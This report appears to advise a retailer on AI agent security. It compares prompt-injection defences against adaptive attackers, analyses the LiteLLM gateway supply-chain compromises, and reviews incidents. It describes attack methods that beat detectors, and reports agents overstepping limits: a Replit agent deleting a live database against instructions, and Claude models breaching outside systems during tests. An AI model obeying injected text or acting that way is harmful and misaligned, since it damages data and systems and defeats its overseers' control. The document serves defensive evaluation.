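The retailer can compare products by setting up a public notebook and giving the notebook's account access to a document index full of invented customer records. A product is worth considering if it reports the whole path from the notebook to the records within a day. If a tool the retailer already owns does this, the money for a new product would be better spent on someone to fix the problems that tool finds.

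## Do runtime controls hold against attackers who adapt?

The support assistant has to read emails from strangers and pay refunds, however well the retailer configures its systems. Its runtime controls must therefore work against attackers who try a different attack when one fails.

Specialists disagree about which runtime controls hold against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attacks but do not stop a determined attacker. Developers often report that their detectors stop nearly every attack in a benchmark, and a company that trusts those figures will treat a detector as a dependable barrier. Narisetty and colleagues would base defenses on fixed rules for actions, by analogy with the fix for SQL injection.

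An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence it faces. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. A defence-aware attacker knows how the defence works, while an iterative attacker tries an attack, observes the result and revises it. Several of the tests below include only one of these abilities.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

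Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against jailbreaks, and the other ten protect against prompt injection.

| Method | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
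| Change the prompt, for example by marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Screen text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the others |
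| Run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The tests used different tasks and models, so the table does not rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues chose from four kinds of attack for each one:

- A gradient attack uses the model's weights to calculate which changes of wording make the unwanted answer more likely. They used it only on RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time.
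- In a reinforcement learning attack, an attacking model makes five attempts in a row and receives a score after each. It had 32 such sessions for each test case, and training then adjusted its weights towards whatever had worked.
- In a search attack, one language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts and another grades the results from 1 to 10. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.
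- Human attackers entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text.

People and the search attack both tried 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Software could therefore match a skilled individual by 2025, and it costs much less to run again.

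### Why low scores on fixed attacks were misleading

A fixed benchmark contains attacks written before the defence existed. Developers can train a defence on those attacks or similar ones, and it may learn their wording without learning what makes them dangerous. AgentDojo's standard attack, for example, puts every malicious goal into the same template, an urgent message addressed to the AI. The search attack found other forms, such as presenting the malicious action as a routine step that the agent had to complete before answering the user. A detector that flagged every text like that would also flag many ordinary business documents.

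A low attack success rate can also come from the model instead of the defence. With no defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the standard attack every time, but the search attack succeeded against it in 75% of cases. A detector that did nothing would therefore have appeared to stop every standard attack on GPT-5 Mini.

This problem gets worse as models improve. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested a recent model on selected older benchmark cases, and no attack succeeded with or without a defence, so all the defences looked equally secure. On newly built cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence, and 7.5% succeeded with either a small classifier or PromptArmor, which uses a language model to clean the text. The agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor but only 40% with the classifier.

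Nasr and colleagues' figures are closer to a worst case than to what the retailer should expect. Their search attack used each detector's confidence score to find wordings that were closer to passing. A dishonest customer sees only whether a reply or a refund arrives. But three of the four detectors are openly available, so an attacker who guessed which one the retailer used could practise on a copy.

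The defences also slowed the search. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, a successful search took a median of 13 queries. With PIGuard in place it took 46, and 29% of the searches failed. But PIGuard also reduced the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

### A weaker attacker against ten defences

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker with much less information. The attacking model is given the general types of defence but not the specific one it faces, and its only feedback is how many times each injection succeeded. It has six rounds to rewrite its injections. The table shows results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older model that is easy to attack.

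| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | AutoDojo attack succeeds | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but more than a quarter of the rewritten ones got through. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The fixed attack added an obvious instruction to the bill, and PIGuard removed it. The rewritten attack was an ordinary-looking notice that the payment account had changed. PIGuard let it through because no sentence in it read like an instruction, and the agent paid the attacker.

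PIGuard still prevented about half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. When Ma and colleagues gave the attacker PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, the attacker's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, largely because text written to pass the detector was less persuasive to the agent.

The last four defences in the table limit actions. DRIFT plans the permitted tool calls in advance but relies partly on a language model to spot malicious text, and AutoDojo more than doubled the attack success rate against it. ROPE, which some of the same researchers developed, blocks a sensitive value such as an account number if it came from untrusted content. AutoDojo's attacks did no better than the fixed ones against ROPE, Progent or CaMeL. Some of its success rates are lower than those of the fixed attacks because Ma and colleagues did not let it reuse an existing attack unchanged,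 whereas a real attacker would use whichever worked better. The figures for Progent and DRIFT are also minimums, since the attacker practised on versions that used a different language model from the final test.

CaMeL's perfect score is less impressive given that its agent completed only 26.3% of tasks. Progent kept most of the agent's usefulness here, but it cut completion from 46.7% to 6.7% on AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks. With ROPE, the agent completed 43.3% of those tasks.

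How much the user lets outside content determine the agent's actions also matters. PIGuard let through 17.3% of attacks when the user specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but the retailer should take it seriously, because an instruction like "Deal with this customer's email" lets the email determine most of what the agent does.

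### The adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues attacked the language model that writes and updates Progent's rules. They injected text that described the malicious action as necessary and already approved, to try to get Progent to add it to the permitted actions. They ran the whole test three times on three of AgentDojo's settings.

| Setting | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
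|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held, but the test was weak. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that ignored every injection in the office setting even without a defence. Without that setting, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. Each setting included only eight user tasks. Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single attack template by hand, did not revise it after seeing the results, and did not try an optimised white-box attack.

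The drop from 4.2% to 2.6% probably occurred because the reassuring wording aimed at the policy model made the agent itself less likely to obey, so it doesn't show that adapting makes attacks worse in general. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that the low rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Under the fixed attack, Progent also reduced task completion from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

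Progent resisted both Narisetty and colleagues' attacker, which knew the defence but did not learn from failures, and AutoDojo's, which learned from successes and failures but did not know the defence. Neither test shows how Progent would do against an attacker with both abilities and a large budget, the kind that defeated the 12 earlier defences.

### Stronger attackers and newer models

Today's models can attack far better than those of 2025. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts between them in each of 100 scenarios. The agents always tried to make the target model carry out a tool call unrelated to the user's task. The call was usually harmless, so the test measures whether a model follows a stranger's instructions rather than whether it recognises a harmful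 request.

With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the attack succeeded in 34% of scenarios against Argon itself, 90% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 99% against Kimi K3. Success also depended heavily on the attacker's ability. Within 150 attempts, attacking agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash never succeeded against Argon, while those running on Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios. A defence that passes a test this year may therefore fail next year against a more capable attacker.

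Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's external defences for these tests, so the results cover only the models. In a small separate run with those defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. Anthropic's injection detector stopped most of the newer Gray Swan attacker's attempts against Claude Opus 5, but nearly one in five still worked.

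Better training can make the model itself more resistant. He et al. trained agents on a varied set of attacks, and iterative attackers then succeeded in 0% to 10% of AgentDojo cases across three models. Variety mattered more than the number of successful attacks. One attack generator succeeded about twice as often as another during training, yet the agent trained on its attacks was easier to fool afterwards because the generator had kept producing similar attacks. The developers tested the method themselves, and outsiders have not yet tried to break it.

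### Attacks that use permitted actions

An attacker who can't get a forbidden action past the rules may be able to corrupt a permitted one. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon built 90 such cases for *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026). In one, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer cites a false policy in the evidence to justify $1,074.99. The agent is supposed to issue a refund, so its choice of tool doesn't reveal the attack.

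Across five models, such attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time with no defence and 15.4% with a tool policy. When suspicious text was detected and removed, attacks that told the agent what to do succeeded only 2.4% of the time, but attacks that made a false claim about the current situation, such as the amount already authorised, succeeded 12.1% of the time.

The retailer's own rules would work better than that tool policy because they compare the refund with the price in the order database. They would still allow a refund based on a false claim that a kettle arrived broken.

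Action controls also have to suit the way an agent works. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style defence to a coding agent that writes free-form shell commands, and neither measurably improved security. This result is consistent with LEANGUARD's difficulty with shell commands, but it applies to those adaptations, not to every version of the two systems.

Systems with several agents need labels that stay attached to data as it passes from one agent to the next. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), giving each agent its own CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Every remaining attack worked because untrusted data lost its label between agents. A version that kept the labels stopped them all. However, these attacks did not adapt to the defences, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence.

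### When a second layer helps

Companies often respond to such results by adding another layer. The share of attacks that get through both layers is the share that the first misses, multiplied by the share of *those* attacks that the second also misses. The second number is easy to get wrong because suppliers publish a product's miss rate for all attacks, not for the attacks that another layer has missed.

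Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 attack emails: 950 demand a refund on someone else's order and 50 ask for a supplier contract. The first detector misses 10% of each kind, so 100 emails get through. The retailer is considering three options for a second layer. Two are detectors that also miss 10% of all attacks, and the third is the rule that refuses refunds on other people's orders. The last column shows what happens if attackers learn to evade the first detector completely.

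| Second layer | Attacks that get through both | If the first detector misses everything |
|---|---|---|
| Detector with unrelated mistakes | 100 × 10% = 10 | 100 |
| Detector that misses 80% of what the first one misses | 100 × 80% = 80 | 800 |
| Refund rule | 5 (the contract requests) | 50 |

The two detectors have the same published miss rate, but one lets through eight times as many attacks as the other. Detectors trained on similar collections of attacks are likely to resemble the one in the second row. Attackers who adapt get through more often than even the first row shows, because someone who can rewrite an email until it passes one detector can usually do the same for two. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

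The refund rule helps more because attackers can't change who owns an order by rewording a request. It doesn't protect the supplier contracts, so the retailer needs a different control for those, such as removing them from the assistant's search index.

Adding detectors also blocks more honest customers. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of the 2,000 daily emails, two detectors with unrelated mistakes will wrongly flag about 40 a day instead of 20. Two detectors that make the same mistakes will flag few extra emails but also catch few extra attacks.

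### The test that would settle the disagreement

Nobody seems to have published a test that gives one strong attacker the same budget against a detector, an action control and a combination of the two, all on a current model. Narisetty and colleagues have proposed much of the method for testing action controls. In their proposal, the attacker would know the policy and optimise against it. It would also try to get untrusted data labelled as trusted, persuade people to approve harmful actions, and leak information through side effects such as error messages.

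The test would need three further conditions to be convincing:

- The attack has to work against the same agent without a defence. The developers of *RAISED* (2026), a training method for agents, tried an adaptive attack whose score stayed at zero in most configurations, so it had nothing to learn from. They rightly declined to count this as evidence that their method resists adaptive attacks.
- Some attacks should use only permitted tools, with a false amount or recipient, as in Zhang and colleagues' cases.
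- The agent should have to act on what it reads, and the results should include completed tasks, requests for human approval and false alarms. Otherwise a control could win by blocking nearly everything.

The case for relying on action controls would be much stronger if they kept forbidden actions near zero while the agent completed almost as many tasks as before. If their failure rates rose as sharply as those of the 12 earlier defences, companies would have to depend more on removing permissions altogether. A detector could still be a dependable barrier if it stopped nearly all of the same attacks with a false positive rate that the retailer's customers would tolerate, but none of the detectors in these tests has done so.

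## Does a gateway reduce risk or concentrate it?

An attacker who can't fool the support assistant can attack the gateway instead. The security company Trend Micro warns that AI gateways are especially valuable targets because they hold keys and cloud credentials in one place, so an attack on the software they depend on can expose them all at once.

LiteLLM provides the most evidence on this question. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that Wiz finds LiteLLM in about a third of cloud environments. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of it.

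### The March 2026 compromise

LiteLLM's developers checked their releases with Trivy, Aqua Security's free scanner for known software flaws. In February, someone stole a Trivy access token. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), Aqua replaced its credentials but left the attacker with some access, which a criminal group called TeamPCP used on 19 March to publish malicious versions of the scanner.

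In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer name three weaknesses that let the poisoned scanner harm the company (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026).

- The build system, which tests and publishes each release, downloaded whichever version of Trivy it was offered.
- Every step of the build ran in one shared environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps.
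- Those secrets included permanent credentials for publishing releases.

The attackers obtained a token for the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public store from which developers install Python software. On 24 March they used it to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, bypassing the normal release process. The malware searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. In the second version, the malware also ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. Some victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM, which was installed because another package depended on it.

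The March incident is better evidence against automatic updates than against gateways. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, was unaffected because its dependencies were fixed to particular versions. Companies that ran the gateway from this image were therefore safe, but a developer who installed the library on a laptop that morning might not have been.

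LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time fits the download count better. At PyPI's estimate of 1,700 LiteLLM installs a minute, only 68,000 installs would occur in 40 minutes, even if every one fetched a malicious version.

### CloudSEK's estimate of the exposure

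In August, CloudSEK (2026), which sells monitoring of AI systems, estimated that the March attacks had potentially exposed more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines. It had obtained files the attackers captured and worked out whose systems they came from.

According to The Hacker News (2026), CloudSEK assigned each file to an organisation using identifying details from the build system, then worked out the owner again from the logs and withheld the match if the two results disagreed. For a high-confidence match, the organisation's own domain had to appear in the evidence. The Hacker News also found that the 434,000 figure refers to captured files and transfers of stolen data, not separate pipelines. CloudSEK says that a match does not prove a successful break-in.

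Most of this exposure began before the LiteLLM breach. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 of the organisations and found that 2,085 of them (95%) appeared in the data before 24 March, too early for anyone to have installed the malicious LiteLLM versions. Trivy is the likely source for most of these. Some of the 2,085 may also have installed a malicious LiteLLM version later, so the remaining 103 are not a count of LiteLLM's victims. SOCRadar's headline nevertheless attributes the exposure of "2,500+ Companies" to the LiteLLM breach.

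At least one company, Mercor, has confirmed that the malicious LiteLLM versions affected it. The FBI warned in July that criminals would probably use credentials stolen in the wider campaign long after the thefts.

### The October 2026 compromise

The second compromise began with a mistake in May. LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental tool for running coding agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, sets out what followed:

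1. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool. There they found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code. The token gave full control of that code without a second login check.
2. The attacker ran programs in the build system to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
3. They tried to change the release process through the normal review but couldn't get approval. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restriction, and redirected the process to a malicious copy of LiteLLM.
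4. On 21 October, they started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Until that week, a release needed approval from a special account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

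LiteLLM had improved its security since March by moving the release process to a separate repository, isolating the build steps, adopting short-lived credentials for PyPI and starting to sign its Docker images. These changes dealt with the theft of a permanent publishing token, but they did not help once an attacker controlled the release process itself. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the process built and signed the malicious version like any other.

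| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| How the attackers published | Stolen PyPI token | LiteLLM's official release process |
| Time on PyPI | 40 minutes (LiteLLM) or 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads from PyPI | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker image | Unaffected | Malicious for 2 hours 34 minutes |

The October times come from PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), which adds that LiteLLM's separate image store for paying enterprise customers was unaffected. The public images stayed up longer than the package because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

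This time the gateway's central position made the theft worse. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* reports that the malware also stole the model suppliers' keys that LiteLLM stores. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that this malware too ran every time Python started. At the retailer, one bad update could have given the attackers the keys for the support assistant, the marketing tools and every other application behind the gateway.

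Wiz supplied the download figure, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense, a practice security companies call LLMjacking. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

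Each compromise traces back to a credential that its owner knew was exposed but did not fully revoke. Aqua made this mistake before March, and LiteLLM made it before October.

### Flaws in the gateway itself

Attackers can also break into a gateway without a poisoned update if it is open to the internet. In research published in September, Wiz scanned 3,074 public LiteLLM servers and found that 9.6% of them, about 295, accepted a default administrator key or required no login. When no login was configured, LiteLLM treated every visitor as an administrator. Some of these servers may have been tests, and the scan could not see gateways on private networks, so the figure doesn't measure the share of companies using LiteLLM that were exposed.

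Shriki describes three further routes into a company's systems.

The first was a flaw in the MCP gateway, which accepts both LiteLLM's own keys and login tokens meant for outside services. When a token was not a valid LiteLLM key, the gateway treated it as a token for an outside service and opened a session, so a made-up token worked. The intruder could then call any tool that the company had opened to all users. If the retailer had opened its refund tool to all users, a stranger could have requested refunds without emailing the assistant, and only the refund rules could have stopped them.

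Attackers exploited this flaw, CVE-2026-59822, on Wiz's decoy servers, and CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. In March, Dholakia and Jaff reported that their investigation had found no way to attack the gateway without logging in. Either they missed the flaw or a later version of the gateway introduced it.

The second route was through LiteLLM's custom guardrails, which are content checks that administrators write in Python and the gateway runs. Wiz found that this code could take full control of the server. An attacker first needed administrator access, but on the servers with a default key or no login, anyone had it.

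The third was a feature that forwards requests to other addresses without checking them. An administrator, or someone with a stolen administrator key, can use it to obtain the server's cloud credentials. LiteLLM has patched the first two problems but does not consider this one a vulnerability and has not changed it.

On 14 October, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another set of flaws and told users to patch immediately, but a week later the newest version was the malicious one.

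### Forty applications or one gateway

Defenders of gateways can reply that thieves also find keys that companies leave scattered. In SOCRadar's data, the March campaign exposed OpenAI keys from 157 organisations and Amazon keys from 321, mostly before the LiteLLM releases existed. The October compromise also started with a powerful token in an experimental tool, the kind of scattered key a gateway is meant to replace.

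In a hypothetical example, a company has 40 applications, each with its own supplier keys and a 2% chance of a breach each year. The company could move all the keys into one gateway with a 1% annual chance of a breach, but a breach there would expose the keys of all 40 applications at once. The expected number of applications that lose their keys each year is 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 without the gateway and 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 with it.

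| Arrangement | Expected applications losing keys in a year | Chance of any loss | Chance of losing all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 separate applications, 2% each | 0.8 | 55% | Practically zero |
| The same, with half the risk from one shared package | 0.8 | 34% | 1% |
| One gateway, 1% | 0.4 | 1% | 1% |
| One gateway, 3% | 1.2 | 3% | 3% |
| Two independent gateways with 20 applications each, 1% each | 0.4 | 2% | 0.01% |

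The gateway in the third row halves the expected loss, but it also replaces frequent small losses with a rare loss of every application at once. With separate applications, the chance of losing even five in the same year is about 0.1%.

The number of applications multiplies both expected losses, so it doesn't affect which is larger. The gateway reduces expected loss only if it is harder to breach than the average application behind it. A neglected gateway, as in the fourth row, is worse on both measures than leaving the keys where they were.

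These figures assume that a total loss is 40 times as bad as a single one. It could be far worse, because the company may have to shut down all its AI systems and replace every key under pressure. The 1% gateway remains the better choice until a total loss is 80 times as bad as a single one (0.8 ÷ 0.01). The figures also leave out breaches of individual applications after the move. A thief who breached one would get a virtual key with a limited budget. If that does a tenth of the damage of a single loss, the gateway's expected loss rises from 0.4 to 0.48.

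The second row weakens the concentration argument. Separate applications are safe from a total loss only if they fail independently. Forty applications that automatically install the same package don't fail independently, because one poisoned release could reach them all, as the March attack showed on a larger scale.

### Measures that change the balance

A company that pins its gateway runs one chosen version until someone deliberately changes it. A company that instead fetched the latest LiteLLM image once a day at a random time would have had about an 11% chance (154 minutes out of 1,440) of getting the October malware, compared with the 1% in the example.

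The pin should include a hash of the file, because attackers can attach a trusted version label to different code. TeamPCP did this to 76 of the 77 version labels on one Trivy component. A signature check is weaker protection because, in October, it would have shown only that the malware came from LiteLLM's official release process.

PyPI also recommends waiting, for example, three days before installing new releases. That would have avoided the malicious packages in both March and October. But the same delay leaves a company open to flaws that attackers are already using, so PyPI advises an exception for security fixes. Instead of allowing automatic updates, the retailer could have an engineer approve the exact patched version, and that approval should come within hours.

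The retailer's gateway only needs to serve the retailer's own applications, so it doesn't need a public address. Keeping it on the internal network and replacing the default administrator key would have stopped outsiders from directly exploiting the weaknesses in Wiz's study. These measures also make a short delay in patching less dangerous. An employee or a compromised application on the same network could still attack the gateway, so the administration pages need their own access rules.

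Private access does not stop a poisoned update, which starts inside the network and sends data out. For that, the retailer should restrict the gateway's outgoing connections to its model suppliers, tool servers and log store. The malware in both compromises sent stolen data to lookalike domains that would not have been on the list of allowed destinations. The March malware could also publish the data through the victim's own GitHub account, so the gateway should not have access to GitHub unless one of its tools needs it.

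**Short-lived credentials.** If the affected gateways had replaced their cloud credentials every hour, most of the credentials stolen in the first hours of the October attack would have expired before the first known test. This protection fails if the malware keeps running, because it can request a new credential whenever the gateway can. Cornelißen reports that the October malware also installed a backdoor. If a model supplier offers only permanent keys, the retailer can set a spending limit with the supplier, which still applies if a thief bypasses the gateway.

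With separate gateways for models and tools, an intruder who used the MCP flaw would have reached the tools but not the supplier keys. But the 0.01% in the table holds only if the two gateways fail independently, and two copies of LiteLLM updated on the same morning would both have received the malware. Updating the less important gateway a few days earlier gives staff a chance to notice a problem before it reaches the other.

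Custom guardrail code should run in a sandbox with no supplier keys, administrator rights or network access. The gateway sends the sandbox a text and gets back a verdict. Someone who inserts malicious code could approve bad texts or read those the sandbox receives, but couldn't take over the gateway. The extra step adds some delay to each request. A company that needs only standard checks can avoid both the risk and the delay by switching off custom code.

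For the retailer, pinning and private administration come first, because they take little effort and address weaknesses that attackers have already used. Splitting the gateway can wait until it serves more than a handful of applications.

### Whether other gateways have a similar record

LiteLLM seems to be the only AI gateway with a public record of two compromised releases in one year, but this is weak evidence that the others are safer. LiteLLM is unusually popular, which attracts attackers and researchers, and anyone can read its code. Wiz's researchers found the flaws they reported by examining that code with an AI coding agent, which they could not have done with a closed product. LiteLLM has also published detailed accounts of its own mistakes, which makes it look worse than a supplier that kept quiet.

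The poisoned updates had little to do with what a gateway does. TeamPCP also targeted Bitwarden's command-line password tool and software from Mistral AI, according to SOCRadar. The flaws Wiz found are more specific to gateways, because they came from accepting several kinds of login, running custom checks and forwarding requests. Other gateways offer similar features, so a buyer should ask how each supplier isolates them.

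A supplier-hosted gateway would free the retailer from handling updates, and LiteLLM's hosted service was unaffected in March. But the supplier would hold many companies' keys, and a single breach could expose them all. Before handing over its keys, the retailer should ask who can approve a release, whether one administrator can override that approval, and how quickly the supplier cancels a key it knows has leaked.

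## Which controls would have stopped real incidents?

Both LiteLLM compromises began with exposed credentials that should have been revoked. Six other cases from 2025 and 2026 had more varied causes, and a company involved in each has confirmed the main facts. For each case, it helps to separate controls that prevent the harmful event from those that detect it and those that limit the damage.

### A malicious email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

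In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they called EchoLeak. An outsider could make Copilot leak company data by sending an employee one email with hidden instructions, without anyone clicking on anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished the fix in May. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that criminals had used it.

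Microsoft already had two relevant controls. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack evaded a classifier that looks for injected instructions, then got around a filter that removes links from Copilot's answers.

Willison (2025) points out that the same kind of attack works on any system that combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The earliest way to stop the attack was to keep outsiders' emails separate from the company files that Copilot searches, although Copilot could then no longer answer questions that need both. Blocking every outside address in Copilot's answers would act later in the attack and restrict Copilot less. Microsoft's link filter attempted this but failed because it was incomplete, so it is uncertain whether a better filter would have stopped the attack.

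Customers had few ways to protect themselves. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* attributes the exposure to the default settings, so stricter ones might have protected some companies. A customer's gateway probably would not have helped, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

### An abandoned test account at McHire

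Many McDonald's restaurants screen job applicants through McHire, a website with a chatbot from Paradox.ai. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry logged in to its administration pages with the password "123456". Claremont Graduate University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025) traces the password to a test account that had been idle since 2019. The researchers could then open strangers' applications because the site did not check which records the account was allowed to see.

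The flaw exposed up to 64 million applications. Because one person can apply several times, the number of applicants may be lower than the 64 million some accounts report. ThaiCERT's *Over 64 Million McDonald’s Job Applications at Risk Due to Default Password* reports that McDonald's disabled the account within an hour of hearing about it, and that Paradox added the missing check the same day. Paradox called the lapse an isolated incident, but Krebs on Security (2025) questions this, citing other recent breaches involving Paradox employees in Vietnam.

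Closing the test account would have kept these two researchers out, but someone with a valid login might still have found that the site didn't check whether users were allowed to see the records they requested. Checking this on every request would have protected the job applications in both cases, and Paradox could have built the check into the site from the start. The retailer's customer lookup, which accepted any name the model supplied, had the same fault.

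The chatbot's model was not involved in the exposure, so a content detector would have had nothing to flag. An ordinary security test of the website would probably have found both faults. A posture tool might also have found them, but only if Paradox had run it, since McDonald's could not normally scan inside a supplier's system.

### Stolen tokens from Salesloft Drift

Criminals did far more damage through Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Customers connect Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. The connection uses OAuth tokens, which work without a password. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that Salesloft confirmed intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens.

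Google reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that from 8 to at least 18 August, the thieves exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and cloud keys. They also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google put the number of potentially affected organisations at over 700 (The Hacker News, 2025).

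The thieves used valid tokens, and Salesforce's core platform had no flaw for them to exploit. The earliest way to stop them was therefore for Salesloft to keep customers' tokens out of reach of anyone who broke into the development platform. It is hard to be sure this would have worked against intruders who had months to look around.

Salesloft could also have made the stolen tokens useless by replacing every token between the end of June and 8 August. Short expiry times alone might not have been enough, because the thieves also had refresh tokens, which programs use to get new access tokens.

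Drift's customers could have restricted the connection to Salesloft's servers. Of the 20 internet addresses that Larsen and colleagues list for the attack, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Salesforce would then have refused connections from all of these, provided Salesloft's servers used fixed addresses.

Nobody detected the theft in time to stop the exports, and Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens only on 20 August. An alert on unusually large exports could have shortened the theft. Customers who had kept passwords and keys out of their support records also had less to lose. The thieves deleted the records of their export jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, so investigators could reconstruct the queries.

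### A deleted database at Replit

An agent can also destroy data even when no attacker is involved. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an online programming service. The agent deleted the application's live database, although Lemkin had told it to make no more changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Lemkin restored the data.

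Lemkin's instruction was clear, but it was only text, and the agent still had credentials that could delete the database. Giving the agent a separate development database and no access to the live one would have prevented the deletion at the earliest point. Replit began to introduce that separation after the incident. Requiring a person's approval might also have prevented the deletion if the request had shown the exact command. Being able to restore the data limited the damage but did not prevent the deletion.

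### Anthropic's agents on real websites

Anthropic has published two sets of cases in which its models acted on real systems during tests. The more serious set came from tests of hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) lists four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

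A network block would have prevented all four incidents, and the testers could have confirmed before each run that the agent could not reach an outside address. That check would not have helped in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute needed a list of permitted targets, enforced outside the model.

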